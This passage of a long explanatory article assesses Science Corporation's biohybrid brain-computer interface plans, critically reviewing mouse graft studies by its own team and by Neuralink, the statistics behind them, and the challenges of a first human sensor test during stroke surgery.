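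The best mouse in the study by Brown and colleagues reached only 0.7 bits per second. Its task was a yes-or-no question about a single light, which limited the rate, so the result doesn't show much about how much information the hardware could carry.

Hodak's comparison with the bundle between the brain's two halves looks weak because it sets synapses against fibres. The implant's billion synapses outnumber the bundle's 200 million fibres, but each of those fibres also branches and forms many synapses. Counted by fibres, a million-neuron implant would have 0.5% of the bundle's capacity, and a five-million-neuron implant would have 2.5%. Faster firing could make up part of the difference. The optic nerve, with about a million fibres, is a better match. A device on that scale would still be far beyond any existing BCI, and it would fit his image of a thirteenth nerve fairly well.

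### From 520 electrodes to hundreds of thousands

The company plans to reach these numbers by stacking thin chips called fins. In the 2025 interview, Hodak said that each fin had 4,000 electrodes and 4,000 microLEDs, and that his team was working to combine the fins into a block a couple of millimetres on each side.

| Device | Recording electrodes | Light sources | Living neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
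| Sensor for the first human test | 520 | None reported | None |
| Mouse implant (Brown and colleagues) | None | One external LED | About 90,000 when loaded |
| One fin (Eagleman) | 4,000 | 4,000 | Not stated |
| Full biohybrid design (Science Corporation) | Hundreds of thousands | Hundreds of thousands | Hundreds of thousands |

A device with 200,000 channels would need 50 fins. If the block is 2 millimetres wide, each fin has 40 micrometres for its chip, lights, electrodes and a layer of cells about 10 micrometres thick. The Next Web reports that the PRIMA eye chip is about 30 micrometres thick, so these dimensions are tight but not absurd. At 400,000 channels, each fin would have only 20 micrometres, and its chip would have to be much thinner than PRIMA.

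Hodak's remark that a million neurons would fill far less than a cubic millimetre is harder to accept. A million round cell bodies, each 10 micrometres across, have a combined volume of about half a cubic millimetre, not counting electronics. In a single layer of wells like those of the mouse implant, they would cover a square nearly 15 millimetres on a side, which explains the interest in stacking.

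Many of the parts exist separately. Science Corporation makes thin films that carry both microLEDs and electrodes. Brown and colleagues mention microLED displays with roughly the same spacing as their wells, but leave aligning the lights with the wells to future versions. Outside the company, Neuroscience News' *3D Bio-Hybrid Device Merges Neurons and Computing* describes a laboratory device, not an implant, in which tens of thousands of living neurons grow through a mesh of electrodes. Science Corporation has not yet published an animal experiment in which one implant illuminates individual neurons and records them electrically.

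The sensor has 520 electrodes, about an eighth as many as one fin and roughly one four-hundredth of the number in a 200,000-channel device. There is little public information about how the sensor would lead to that device, beyond the plan to add a living layer later. The company has not disclosed whether the sensor uses the same electrodes or amplifiers as the fins, or whether it has any microLEDs. It also has not explained how a sensor that records from the cortex beneath it would become a stack of chips with neurons between them.

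The sensor's electrodes must pick up much fainter signals than the electrodes in a fin, so the best electrode for one device may be a poor choice for the other. The two devices could more easily share a casing, power supply, data link and way of attaching the implant to the skull. If they do, the first human test could settle some practical questions for the later device.

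## What have living-neuron implants done in animals?

The closest animal test of the biohybrid design is a mouse study that Science Corporation released in November 2024, in which mice learned to notice when light switched on neurons that researchers had placed on their brains. Neuralink's patent describes similar work from a few years earlier, including mice that learned to control such neurons. Before both projects, researchers had tried many times to put living tissue between a brain and a machine, sometimes in people.

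### Forerunners

The oldest approach encourages the brain's own cells to grow into the implant, rather than adding neurons. In an early version, fibres from the surrounding cortex grew into a glass cone that held a gold wire and a piece of sciatic nerve, the large nerve of the leg. The review *Integrating living biomaterials into neuroelectronic systems* describes recordings that lasted 11 months. The signal tended to improve at first, as fibres filled the cone, and then stayed fairly steady.

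Philip Kennedy's group later replaced the nerve with growth-promoting chemicals to make the neurotrophic electrode, the glass cone that Hodak cites as the first purpose-built BCI in a patient. It was 1.5 millimetres long and at most 0.4 millimetres wide, according to the review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*. The first recipient was a woman with late-stage ALS. Once the signal settled, she quickly learned to move a cursor up and down. The implant worked for 76 days, until the last days of her life.

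Another recipient, whom a stroke had left almost completely paralysed, had the electrode for about a decade. In *Histological Confirmation of Myelinated Neural Filaments*, Gearing and Kennedy (2020) examined the tip and found nerve fibres inside it, with their fatty insulation, and no scarring. This is a single case, and Kennedy developed the electrode, but it is evidence from an unusually long period that brain tissue can integrate with an implant. The design is not widely used. The review *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* notes that it is hard to implant and has few channels, and the cone still has to go into the cortex.

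Another group, led by D. Kacy Cullen, makes "living electrodes" by growing neurons in a thin column of gel until their axons run along its length. The researchers then insert the column into a rat's cortex. The axons have already grown most of the distance before surgery, but inserting the column damages tissue.

Science Corporation also credits a 2015 experiment at Stanford in which Blake Byers turned skin cells from a patient with Parkinson's disease into neurons and grafted them into a rat. When he excited the graft, distant parts of the rat's brain became active, which suggests that the new cells had joined its circuits.

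Experiments with organoids provide evidence that signals also travel from brain to graft. A cortical organoid is a small ball of neurons and other cells, grown from human stem cells, that resembles developing cortex in some respects. A team led by the University of California, San Diego, implanted organoids in the cortex of mice and recorded from the organoids with transparent electrodes. According to the National Eye Institute, the organoids responded to visual stimuli, so information from the mice's eyes was reaching the human tissue. But an organoid is poorly suited to a device with hundreds of thousands of channels, because its neurons lie in a thick clump, with most of them far from any electrode.

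### A well for every neuron

Brown and colleagues write that a useful implant of this kind would need three things. Its layout must allow access to a very large number of neurons, most of the neurons must survive the operation, and the animal must be able to use the signals the neurons send.

The team made a 5-millimetre-square sheet of tiny wells and glued it to a round glass coverslip. Each well is 10 micrometres wide and 15 micrometres deep, about the right size for one cell body. The wells are spaced 15 micrometres apart, centre to centre, so the sheet has room for about 118,000.

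The neurons came from the cortex of mouse embryos. The researchers covered the sheet with liquid containing the cells and spun it in a centrifuge for five minutes, which pushed the cells into the wells. To see how well this worked, they stained 23 loaded sheets with a dye that marks cell nuclei. On average, 77% of wells contained a nucleus, so a typical implant started with about

118,000 × 0.77 ≈ 91,000 neurons

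The team bathed each loaded sheet overnight in a virus that carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein, together with a green fluorescent tag, and then washed the virus off. A surgeon then removed a 5-millimetre disc of the mouse's skull and the tough membrane under it, and laid the sheet on the brain with the cells facing down. The glass stayed in place as a window, so the researchers could look at the graft through a microscope and shine light on it.

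Three weeks later, 52% of the wells in 13 implants held glowing neurons, or about 61,000 per implant. When researchers inject neurons into the brain through a needle, usually fewer than a quarter survive. Brown and colleagues think their method did better because it tears fewer blood vessels. The cells also lie in a single layer, so none is stuck in the middle of a clump.

The 52% is a share of all the wells, including any that were empty at implantation, so it isn't quite a survival rate. Counting the loaded cells meant killing them, so the team could not count the same implant before and after surgery. If the implanted sheets started out as full as the stained ones, about two-thirds of the loaded wells (52 ÷ 77) still held a glowing neuron. The survival rate could be higher, because a healthy neuron that failed to take up the gene looks like an empty well. Other cells could survive at a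 lower rate, since embryonic neurons from the same strain of mouse are about the easiest kind to graft.

The neurons also grew fibres into the brain, forming a dense mesh that was visible under the microscope in the top of the cortex, about 50 micrometres below the wells. To get there, the fibres had to pass through the pia, a thin membrane that normally keeps cells out of the brain. A few axons reached much deeper layers, although the team could examine only a limited number of tissue slices because the cortex tore when they removed the implants.

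In three mice, the researchers used neurons with a gene that makes them brighten when they are active. The neurons were active without stimulation, and different groups were active at different times. This shows that the cells were healthy and maturing, but not that they had connected to the brain, because neurons in a dish also fire on their own.

### Can a mouse notice its graft?

To test whether the graft could convey information to the mouse, the team taught mice a simple task. The mouse began each trial by poking its nose into the middle of three holes. In some trials, a fibre attached to the window then delivered ten flashes of blue light over half a second. The mouse could get water from the left hole if there had been flashes and from the right hole if there had not. A separate lamp came on in every trial to hide any stray light from the fibre.

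Training continued until the mouse passed a set mark in two sessions running, or until it had done 21 sessions. The team trained five groups:

| Group | What the mice received | Mice that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Biohybrid | Implant holding light-sensitive neurons | 5 of 9 |
| Positive control | Light-sensitive protein in their own cortical neurons | 6 of 7 |
| Negative control | A gene in their own neurons that does not make them respond to light | 0 of 4 |
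| Cells only | Implant holding neurons without the light-sensitive protein | 0 of 4 |
| Virus only | Implant washed in the virus but holding no neurons | 0 of 4 |

The biohybrid mice that passed needed 9.6 days on average, almost the same as the positive controls, which needed 9.5.

None of the mice in the last three groups passed. Each group tested a different way a mouse might have passed without using the graft. The negative controls could have used heat, sound or a glimpse of the light. The cells-only mice could have used the same cues, and would also have shown any effect of the implant itself. The virus-only group tested whether leftover virus had made the mouse's own brain cells sensitive to light.

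### How the team scored the mice

The percentage of correct answers would be a misleading score, because mice often prefer one side. A mouse that always goes left gets every flash trial right without detecting anything. Brown and colleagues therefore used a measure called *d*′ ("d-prime"), which compares how often the mouse goes left when there are flashes with how often it goes left when there are none:

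*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the hit rate, the share of flash trials in which the mouse correctly goes left. *F* is the false-alarm rate, the share of no-flash trials in which it goes left. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1.

The measure assumes that the mouse has an internal sense that a flash occurred, that the strength of this sense varies randomly from trial to trial, and that the mouse goes left when it is strong enough. *d*′ is how much stronger the sense is, on average, after real flashes. A mouse that becomes more willing to go left will have more hits and more false alarms, but the same *d*′.

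Suppose a mouse has 73% hits and 27% false alarms. Then

*d*′ = 0.613 − (−0.613) ≈ 1.23

The pass mark was a *d*′ above 1.25, so this mouse would just miss it. With 74% hits and 26% false alarms, it would score 1.29 and pass. A mouse with a strong preference for the left could also pass with 95% hits and 65% false alarms, although it would be right only 65% of the time if the two trial types were equally common.

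The five successful mice almost certainly detected something, because a mouse is very unlikely to pass by guessing. Sessions lasted 30 minutes or about 100 trials. If half of 100 trials had flashes, a guessing mouse's *d*′ would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.25. The pass mark is five standard deviations above zero, and the mouse had to reach it twice in a row.

The researchers also calculated how much information the mice received, using a formula that the BCI researcher Jonathan Wolpaw made standard in the field. For a choice between two equally likely options, with a share *p* of correct answers and *T* seconds per trial, the rate in bits per second is

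*B* = [1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] / *T*

A perfectly reliable answer to a yes-or-no question is worth one bit. The other two terms are negative and reduce the value when the mouse makes mistakes. A mouse that is right 85% of the time in trials of 1.5 seconds reaches

*B* = (1 − 0.199 − 0.411) / 1.5 ≈ 0.26 bits per second

The nine biohybrid mice averaged 0.25 bits per second in their best sessions. The standard deviation was 0.24, nearly as large as the average, so scores varied widely from mouse to mouse.

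The methods section of the study prints a different formula, with *p* in place of 1 + *p* log₂ *p*:

*B* = [*p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] / *T*

For the same mouse, the printed formula gives 0.29 instead of 0.26. The two formulas agree when a mouse is always right or only guessing, but the printed one gives higher values in between, by about a third at 75% correct. This may just be a typing error. If the team's software used the printed formula, the published rates are somewhat too high.

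Brown and colleagues make too much of the bit rate being "positive". Wolpaw's formula never gives a negative result, and a guessing mouse will almost always score slightly above zero in its best session because its accuracy will rarely be exactly 50%. The important figure is how far the rate is above zero. The published rates also count only the time within trials, so they overstate how much information a mouse received per minute.

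### How strong is the evidence?

The group comparison is weaker than the table makes it look, because the groups are so small. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a result at least this uneven if the groups did not really differ. The biohybrid and virus-only groups together have 13 mice, five of which passed. If those five passes were spread at random over the 13 mice, the probability that all of them would land in the biohybrid group is

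C(9,5) / C(13,5) = 126 / 1,287 ≈ 0.10

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* mice out of *n*. Researchers usually want this probability, the *p*-value, to be below 0.05. The comparison with the cells-only group gives the same 0.10.

Combining the two groups strengthens the evidence. Five of nine against none of eight gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.03. Adding the four negative controls lowers it to about 0.006, but those mice are less comparable because they had no sheet of wells on their brains.

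The study reports a *p*-value below 0.005, but for a test of all five groups at once. The result mostly reflects how well the positive controls did, and it would have been significant even if all nine biohybrid mice had failed.

Pooling the control groups makes sense for checking whether the mice saw or felt the light. It is less convincing as a check on stray virus, because only the virus-only group tests for that, and imperfectly. Some virus might stay on or inside the neurons when the team washes the implant, then spread to the mouse's own brain cells after surgery. An implant without neurons could not carry virus into the brain this way.

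The researchers occasionally saw glowing cell bodies in the upper cortex but could not tell whether these were grafted neurons that had moved out of their wells or the mouse's own cells. They think such cells were too few to matter, since the virus-only mice failed the task and showed no glow. But they cite earlier work in which mice could detect the stimulation of only several hundred neurons, so a small amount of stray virus might be enough for a mouse to pass the task.

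Even if the light acted only on the graft, the signal may not have crossed synapses. Brown and colleagues think it probably did but could not rule out other routes. When many neurons fire together, they release potassium into the surrounding fluid and create electric fields, and both can affect nearby cells without a synapse. A mouse could perform this task using any of these routes, but the difference is crucial for the biohybrid device, because potassium and electric fields affect everything nearby and could not carry a separate message from each neuron. Repeating the task with the graft's synapses blocked could show whether the signal depends on them.

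It is also unclear how many neurons the light activated. If all 61,000 labelled neurons fired at each of the ten flashes, they would produce about 600,000 spikes, consistent with the team's estimate of hundreds of thousands. But the fibre was only 0.4 millimetres wide, and the sheet was more than ten times as wide. If most of the light fell within a circle 1 millimetre across, it reached only about 3% of the sheet, or roughly 1,900 labelled neurons.

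In both cases the single light was either on or off, so the mice never had to distinguish between grafted neurons or between patterns. A device with hundreds of thousands of channels would depend on that ability. The implant had no electrodes, so the experiment also could not test reading from the brain.

It is unclear why four of the biohybrid mice failed. The team had checked before training that every mouse had a visible graft, and the mice that failed had about as many glowing neurons as those that passed. If a few hundred neurons are enough, the number of surviving neurons may not have been the problem. Their fibres may have connected better in some mice than in others. One of the seven positive controls also failed, so some mice may be poor at the task.

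With nine mice, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 86%. The groups were also too small to reveal anything but a very large difference, so it means little that the biohybrid mice did not do significantly worse than the positive controls.

### What Neuralink's mice add

The experiments in Neuralink's patent help with two of these gaps. The team tested reading from the brain and put genes into the neurons without using a virus.

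Neuralink's graft was also simpler. The researchers dripped neurons from mouse embryos onto the cortex, let them settle and covered them with glass. The patent calls the graft "layer zero" because it lies on top of layer 1, the outermost layer of the cortex. Over roughly the first two weeks, it thickened from about 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres. At first, many of its neurons fired together in waves. Inside BCI reports that by about four weeks their activity looked like that of ordinary cortex.

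Eleven mice took part in the reading task. Their grafted neurons glowed more brightly when active, and a microscope measured the glow. The researchers chose two small sets of these neurons, and software computed

cursor = average activity of set 1 − average activity of set 2

The software turned this value into a tone, and the mouse received water if it raised the tone to a target pitch within 30 seconds. General excitement would not help much, because it would tend to raise activity in both sets equally. As a group, the mice did better than chance by the third day. Nine other mice, which had to control neurons in their own cortex, did so on the fourth.

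Two further checks suggest that the mice had learned the task. When the researchers played a tone recorded in an earlier session, which no longer depended on the neurons, success fell to chance. When they swapped the roles of the two sets, success dropped sharply, then recovered when they swapped them back. A mouse could control the grafted neurons only if signals from its brain could reach them. The researchers also used a microscope to examine where the graft's fibres met the brain, and found proteins typical of synapses there.

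This is the best evidence from either project that information can pass from the brain to a surface graft. But only a few neurons controlled the tone, and the mice met the researchers' standard in 40 of 86 sessions. The experiment also required fixing each mouse's head under a large microscope. According to the patent, the glow of some neurons may have included light from their neighbours' fibres.

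Sending signals into the brain worked less well. Neuralink tested mice on a light-detection task similar to Science Corporation's but with a lower pass mark, a *d*′ above 1 (about 69% hits and 31% false alarms). Three of seven mice with light-sensitive grafts passed, after 21 days on average. All six mice with the light-sensitive protein in their own neurons passed, in about 11 days. None of the five mice without the protein passed.

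On its own, the difference between three of seven grafted mice passing and none of five control mice passing is weak evidence, with a *p*-value of about 0.2. The grafted mice may also have had more training time. If those that passed took 21 days on average and their times varied, at least one passed after day 21, but the team stopped training the control mice after three weeks. None of the control mice had a graft without the protein, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of the light-sensitive neurons from the effect of having a graft.

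According to the patent, the failures occurred because too few of the grafted cells took up the light-sensitive gene. When cells were tested in a dish, about 11% took it up. At Science Corporation, at least half the wells held neurons with the gene, and the mice that passed did so in less than half the time. These results fit that explanation, but the implants and training also differed.

The two light-detection experiments are more convincing together than separately. Eight of 16 mice with light-sensitive grafts passed, compared with none of 17 control mice, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.001. That value is rough because the experiments had different designs and pass marks, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the combined results. Stray virus is also unlikely to explain them, since Neuralink used short electrical pulses to get the gene into the cells. Mice can therefore probably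 detect activity in neurons on the surface of their brains. Neither team tested whether mice can tell different neurons apart.

Brown and colleagues call the 2024 result the first use of a biohybrid implant in a BCI task. But Neuralink's patent application, published in March 2023, had already described mice using grafted neurons in two such tasks, and Mardinly contributed to both projects. Science Corporation added the sheet of wells, which keeps each neuron in a known place where a future device could give it its own light and electrode.

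Neuralink owns the patent on the earlier work, which could become a problem for Science Corporation. According to Inside BCI, the patent has 18 claims. One independent claim covers a graft that a device stimulates with light, and two other independent claims cover grafted cells attached to electrodes. All of them require the cells to grow into the brain from its surface. Science Corporation's design has similar features, but whether the patent covers it depends on the wording of the claims. It is not publicly known whether Neuralink has licensed the patent to anyone.

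### Evidence since 2024

Inside BCI reported in November 2026 that the mouse study had still not been peer-reviewed two years after its release. Science Corporation's technology page shows a microscope image of fibres from a biohybrid graft spreading through brain tissue. The page describes the fibres' connections as "capable of transmitting information", but does not give the number of animals, the type of neuron or any measurement of the signals.

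The company may have stronger unpublished results. In 2024, Hodak called the published mouse study only a small part of the company's work. He also said the company was developing its device with neurons made from stem cells, which the study did not use. The most useful new result would be an animal experiment with those cells in which the implant stimulates and records from individual neurons.

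## What would happen in the first operation, and what could it show?

The first patient may be someone whose brain is swelling after a large stroke. The Next Web gives the example of a craniectomy, in which surgeons remove a piece of skull and leave it out for a time to give the brain room to swell. Günel would lay the sensor on the cortex while the skull is open.

Strokes of this kind usually begin when a clot blocks the middle cerebral artery, which supplies most of the outer side of one half of the brain. Much of the tissue it feeds dies, and the damaged area swells over the next few days. The skull can't expand, so the pressure rises, cuts off blood to healthy tissue and can crush the brainstem, which controls breathing. In a 2007 pooled analysis of three European trials, 22% of patients who had a craniectomy died within a year, compared with 71% of those who did not. Many survivors remain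 severely disabled.

The surgeon folds back the scalp and removes a plate of bone, usually at least 12 centimetres across. The surgeon then cuts open the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, and the swollen cortex bulges into the gap. Günel could place the sensor at this point. In an ordinary craniectomy, the surgeon then covers the brain with a loose patch, closes the scalp without the bone and sends the patient to intensive care. A second operation, often months later, restores the skull.

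The opening is far larger than a pea-sized sensor needs, so Günel could choose where to put it. If the sensor stayed in, staff could record from it for days in intensive care, and Günel might be able to remove it during the second operation.

The case for the plan is that the sensor adds very little risk and time to an operation the patient needs anyway. That is convincing if Günel removes the sensor before he closes the scalp. A sensor left in place could cause bleeding or infection, interfere with brain scans, or press into the cortex, since there is no bone above to protect it.

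### What the company has not disclosed

Science Corporation has not disclosed how long the sensor would stay on the brain. The published outline is consistent with recording for a few minutes during surgery or for several weeks, and only a longer recording could show much about stability.

It is also unclear how the sensor gets power and sends out data. A wire through the skin would be simplest, but it would give bacteria a way in. A wireless device is also possible. *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface* (2025) describes a flexible chip 50 micrometres thick that sits under the dura. The chip has 65,536 electrodes but only 1,024 channels, so it can record from only a fraction of the electrodes at once. Science Corporation has not said whether all 520 of its sensor's electrodes can record at the same time.

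The data rate depends on what the company wants to detect. Single spikes require about 20,000 samples a second on each electrode. At 10 bits per sample, the sensor would produce

520 × 20,000 × 10 ≈ 104 million bits per second

Recording the combined activity of many cells requires only about 1,000 samples a second, for a total of 5 million bits per second, which is much easier to send wirelessly.

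The company has not published how many patients will take part or what results would count as a pass for safety or signal quality. The size of each electrode and the stiffness of the sensor are also unknown, and both strongly affect what the sensor can record.

### What an electrode on the surface picks up

Every active cell near an electrode contributes to the voltage there. The earlier formula for a single current source extends to many sources by adding up their contributions:

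*V* = (1 / 4π*σ*) × (*I*₁/*r*₁ + *I*₂/*r*₂ + …)

*σ* is again the conductivity of the fluid, and *r* is the distance from the electrode to each current *I* entering or leaving a cell. Far from a neuron, the effects of these currents mostly cancel, and what remains falls roughly as the inverse square of the distance. A single neuron therefore has little effect unless it is very close to the electrode.

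Large groups of neurons can still produce a strong signal if they are active together. If *N* cells each contribute a voltage *a*, the voltages add up to *Na* when they rise and fall in step, but only to about *a*√*N* when their timing is unrelated. For 10,000 cells contributing 0.01 microvolts each, the total is 100 microvolts if they are in step and about 1 microvolt if their timing is unrelated.

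Surface electrodes mostly record the summed input to many neurons instead of their spikes. Currents at synapses last ten milliseconds or more, and neighbouring neurons often receive input together, so these currents overlap and add up. Many of the cortex's main neurons also stand side by side, pointing towards the surface, which lines up their currents. Spikes last about a millisecond, so they rarely overlap enough to add up in the same way.

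Researchers can still get a rough measure of firing from the signal's strength above about 80 hertz, known as high gamma activity, which tends to rise when the neurons below fire more. Surface BCIs often use it to detect movement or speech.

Electrodes on the surface of the brain can sometimes detect single spikes. *Translational Organic Neural Interface Devices at Single Neuron Resolution* (Hassan, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports recordings from seven people who were having electrodes placed deep in the brain to treat movement disorders. Before placing those electrodes, surgeons laid a thin film with 64 electrodes on the cortex through a hole 17 millimetres wide. No recording lasted more than 26 minutes. Software separated the spikes into 229 groups, each apparently from one neuron, or about one neuron for every two electrodes in a session.

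This was possible partly because each contact was a square only 20 micrometres wide, close to the size of a cell body. A larger contact averages the voltage over more tissue, which dilutes a signal that is strong only in one spot. The film was also thin enough to follow the folds of the brain, and it had holes that let fluid escape from underneath. Trapped fluid would separate the electrodes from the tissue and weaken the recorded spikes.

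The contacts also had to be quiet. An electrode produces random noise of about

*V*ₙ = √(4*kTR*Δ*f*)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature, *R* is the electrical resistance of the contact and Δ*f* is the range of frequencies recorded. At body temperature, over the range that Hassan and colleagues used for spikes, a resistance of one million ohms gives about 6 microvolts of noise. A tenth of that resistance gives about 2. Small contacts normally have a high resistance, so the team coated them with a conducting polymer to lower it. The neurons they identified had spikes averaging 93 microvolts, and sessions with less noise yielded more neurons.

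Science Corporation's sensor might meet these conditions, but a rigid chip with larger contacts probably would not. If the sensor did not detect single spikes, it could measure only groups of cells. The test would not be a failure, since surface BCIs can work without single spikes.

### How close together are 520 electrodes?

The only public guide to the sensor's size is the description "pea-sized". Assume that the electrodes spread evenly over a disc 8 millimetres wide. The disc has an area of about 50 square millimetres, so each electrode has

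50.3 / 520 ≈ 0.097 square millimetres

to itself. The square root gives a spacing of about 0.31 millimetres between centres. If the disc were 5 millimetres wide, the spacing would be 0.19 millimetres, and for 10 millimetres it would be 0.39. The true figure could fall outside this range if "pea-sized" describes the whole package and the electrodes cover only part of it.

The sensor's electrodes would be 0.3 millimetres apart, much closer than the 1 to 10 millimetres normal in hospital grids. Precision Neuroscience's film comes close to that density, with 1,024 electrodes 0.4 millimetres apart over a square 12 millimetres wide. The comparison figures come from *Microscale organization and separability of upper extremity representations* (Borges, Qureshi and colleagues, 2026), a study whose authors include Precision employees. UC San Diego's *New sensor grids record human brain signals in record-breaking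 resolution* (2022) had already announced human recordings with grids of 1,024 and 2,048 sensors. Therefore, neither the number nor the spacing of Science Corporation's electrodes would be a first.

The electrodes look close enough together to map hand movements. In one patient in the Precision study, moving the thumb activated about 3.4 square millimetres of motor cortex, and moving the ring finger activated about 6. The assumed sensor would have roughly 35 electrodes over the thumb area and 62 over the ring finger area. The finger areas overlapped heavily, so extra electrodes would not give each finger its own signal. Moving the shoulder activated 41 square millimetres, equal to most of the disc's area.

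Electrodes spaced evenly 0.3 millimetres apart are poorly suited to identifying individual neurons, however, because each neuron would probably be detected on one electrode at most. Hassan and colleagues arranged some of their electrodes in groups of four, with about 0.02 millimetres between neighbours and 1 millimetre between groups. They detected 35% of the neurons on more than one electrode in a group, which made those neurons easier to tell apart, but they never detected a neuron in two groups. The company could instead place its electrodes in tight clusters, but this would leave larger gaps between the clusters.

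### Earlier recordings during surgery

Researchers often record brain activity during operations that patients need anyway. *A modular and flexible pipeline for intraoperative electrode reconstruction and localization* uses data from 38 people who were having surgery for tumours, epilepsy or movement disorders at two Boston hospitals. *Intraoperative microseizure detection using a high-density micro-electrocorticography electrode array* describes similar recordings, made with up to 256 surface electrodes, in nine people with epilepsy and four with movement disorders.

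The closest commercial precedent is Precision's film. Surgeons placed it on the brains of its first five patients while mapping brain activity during operations, according to Fierce Biotech's *Precision Neuroscience study explores 1st human recipients*. The results, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2025, showed that the film could both record from the brain and stimulate it. The FDA cleared the film for up to 30 days of use in April 2025, according to Dina (2026), *'The brain can recover': Ackman backs Precision Neuroscience*.

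The later study by Borges and colleagues gives a better idea of what such an array can pick up. Eleven patients stayed awake during surgery for movement disorders and made rock, paper and scissors gestures. In motor cortex, high gamma activity began to rise about a quarter of a second before the hand moved. Eight of the 11 patients showed a significant response.

The team then tried to identify the gestures from the recordings of the five patients with the clearest responses. For three of them, software chose among four changes of gesture and was right 50–53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For the other two, it chose among six options and was right 50% of the time for one and 23% for the other, compared with 17% for guessing. These results are modest, even though the array had almost twice as many electrodes as Science Corporation's sensor and the patients had no major stroke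 in the cortex being recorded and could follow instructions. Placement accounts for some of the difference, since several arrays missed the hand area of the motor cortex.

Paradromics also began with a temporary recording. Surgeons at the University of Michigan briefly placed its 421-electrode device in a person who was having part of the temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy (Fromson, *University of Michigan team leads first in-human recording*). The electrodes go 1.5 millimetres into the cortex, according to the review *Advances in large-scale electrophysiology with high-density microelectrode arrays*. Surgeons usually limit tests of penetrating electrodes like these to tissue they are about to remove, where damage matters less, but a surface sensor doesn't need that precaution.

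Ryu, the company's chief medical officer, told Fromson that the procedure "demonstrates" that the device can be safely implanted. One brief placement can show that the surgical method works but can't establish safety. Still, Paradromics used the experience as a step towards its long-term trial, and Science Corporation could do the same with its first operations.

None of these patients had a freshly injured, swollen brain. *Spreading Depolarization as a Therapeutic Target in Severe Ischemic Stroke* (Chau, Davis and colleagues, 2022) is the best match for Science Corporation's plan. The University of New Mexico team studied ten people who had a craniectomy after a large stroke. After opening the dura, surgeons laid a strip of six platinum electrodes on the cortex, near the apparent edge of the dead tissue. A wire ran from the strip under the scalp. The team reported no harm from the strips.

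In five of the ten patients, the strip recorded almost nothing, which is consistent with it lying over dead tissue. In the other five, the team recorded for between 74 and 234 hours. So a strip can record from the cortex for days after this operation, but the signal depends heavily on where the electrodes lie.

### Recording from an injured brain

A large stroke leaves a core of dead tissue, which produces no electrical activity. The review *Microglia Modulate Cortical Spreading Depolarizations After Ischemic Stroke* describes the tissue around the core as alive but short of blood, with weakened activity. The core can expand for days, so a sensor placed on living cortex may end up on dead cortex without moving.

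The fast signals that BCIs rely on are especially vulnerable. In *Spatial and temporal frequency band changes during infarct induction*, researchers permanently closed the middle cerebral artery in six pigs and recorded from the surface of the brain for about a day. Near the blockage, activity at all frequencies fell immediately. Farther away, fast activity disappeared immediately, while slow activity declined over hours. In an area fed by a different artery, activity in every frequency range except fast gamma declined after eight hours.

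This suggests placing the sensor as far from the stroke as the opening allows, preferably over cortex with a separate blood supply. Chau and colleagues aimed for the edge of the injury to study how the damage spreads, but Science Corporation has no need to do so if its main goal is to test the electronics. Its sensor is also much smaller than a strip, which typically spans about 5 centimetres, so it is less likely than a strip to touch active tissue if the site is poorly chosen.

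The New Mexico team was looking for spreading depolarisations, in which neurons lose almost all of the voltage across their membranes and fall silent, and the silence spreads slowly through the cortex. Healthy tissue recovers, but tissue that is short of blood can suffer further damage. The five patients with usable recordings had 204 of these waves in 644 hours, or about one every three hours. Individual patients had between 7 and 104.

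Waves of spreading depolarization would complicate the test, because they silence the cortex, and an electrode over silent cortex can look broken. They would also provide a strong signal without the patient having to do anything. Palopoli-Trojani, Trumpis and colleagues tracked such waves with dense arrays in awake rats (*High-density cortical µECoG arrays concurrently track spreading depolarizations*, 2024). The waves move at 3 to 6 millimetres a minute and can shift the voltage by 20 millivolts, about 200 times the size of a typical spike recorded outside a cell.

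A wave at that speed would take 80 to 160 seconds to cross an 8-millimetre sensor, reaching each new electrode 3 to 6 seconds after the last. Faulty electronics would be unlikely to produce that pattern. To record the voltage shift itself, the sensor would need amplifiers that can follow very slow changes. Many BCI amplifiers filter these changes out, and a sensor that used one would show only the silence.

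Swelling also changes how the sensor touches the brain. At first the swollen cortex may press firmly against it, which should help the signal. As the swelling goes down, the cortex can sink away from the sensor and fluid can fill the gap. The signal would then weaken even though the electrodes and neurons had not changed.

### Anaesthesia, drugs and an unconscious patient

The patient would be under general anaesthesia during the operation and often sedated for days afterwards. Common anaesthetics replace the fast, irregular activity of an awake brain with large, slow waves. At high doses, the cortex can go quiet for seconds at a time. Neurons still spike at ordinary doses. Hassan and colleagues recorded single neurons in both anaesthetised and awake patients, but the rhythms around the spikes differed.

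Other treatments can change the recording. One of the stroke patients in New Mexico had repeated spreading depolarisations and was becoming less responsive, so doctors gave the patient ketamine, an anaesthetic. They mistakenly started with 0.5 milligrams an hour instead of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight an hour, and this had no visible effect. After the team corrected the mistake and raised the dose to 2 milligrams per kilogram an hour, the patient had only one more spreading depolarisation during the rest of the recording.

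The strength of the electrical activity next to the dead tissue also rose, to about the level of more distant cortex. This was a single patient, who might have improved anyway, but the case shows how a change of drug could make a sensor appear to improve. Fever, blood pressure and exhaled carbon dioxide were also associated with the number of waves. Chau and colleagues estimated that each extra degree of body temperature raised the odds of a wave by about 60%, but that figure is uncertain because they studied only five patients. Science Corporation would need a minute-by-minute record of the patient's treatment to interpret its data.

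An unconscious patient cannot try to move a hand or say a word, so the test could not include the training session that a BCI decoder needs. The stroke may also have destroyed the part of the cortex that would provide the signal. Patients in Cortec's stroke study, by contrast, receive stimulation during rehabilitation sessions, according to UW Medicine's *Implant may help brain rewire after stroke*, so they are awake and can take part.

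Günel's team could still test for a response. Surgeons often send small electrical pulses through a nerve at the wrist and look for a response in the cortex about 20 milliseconds later. Averaging over hundreds of pulses removes most of the unrelated activity, and the response usually still occurs under anaesthesia. A response on the expected electrodes at the expected time would show that the sensor was recording brain activity rather than electrical interference. The test works only if the sensor lies near the area that handles touch and the stroke has spared the pathway to it.

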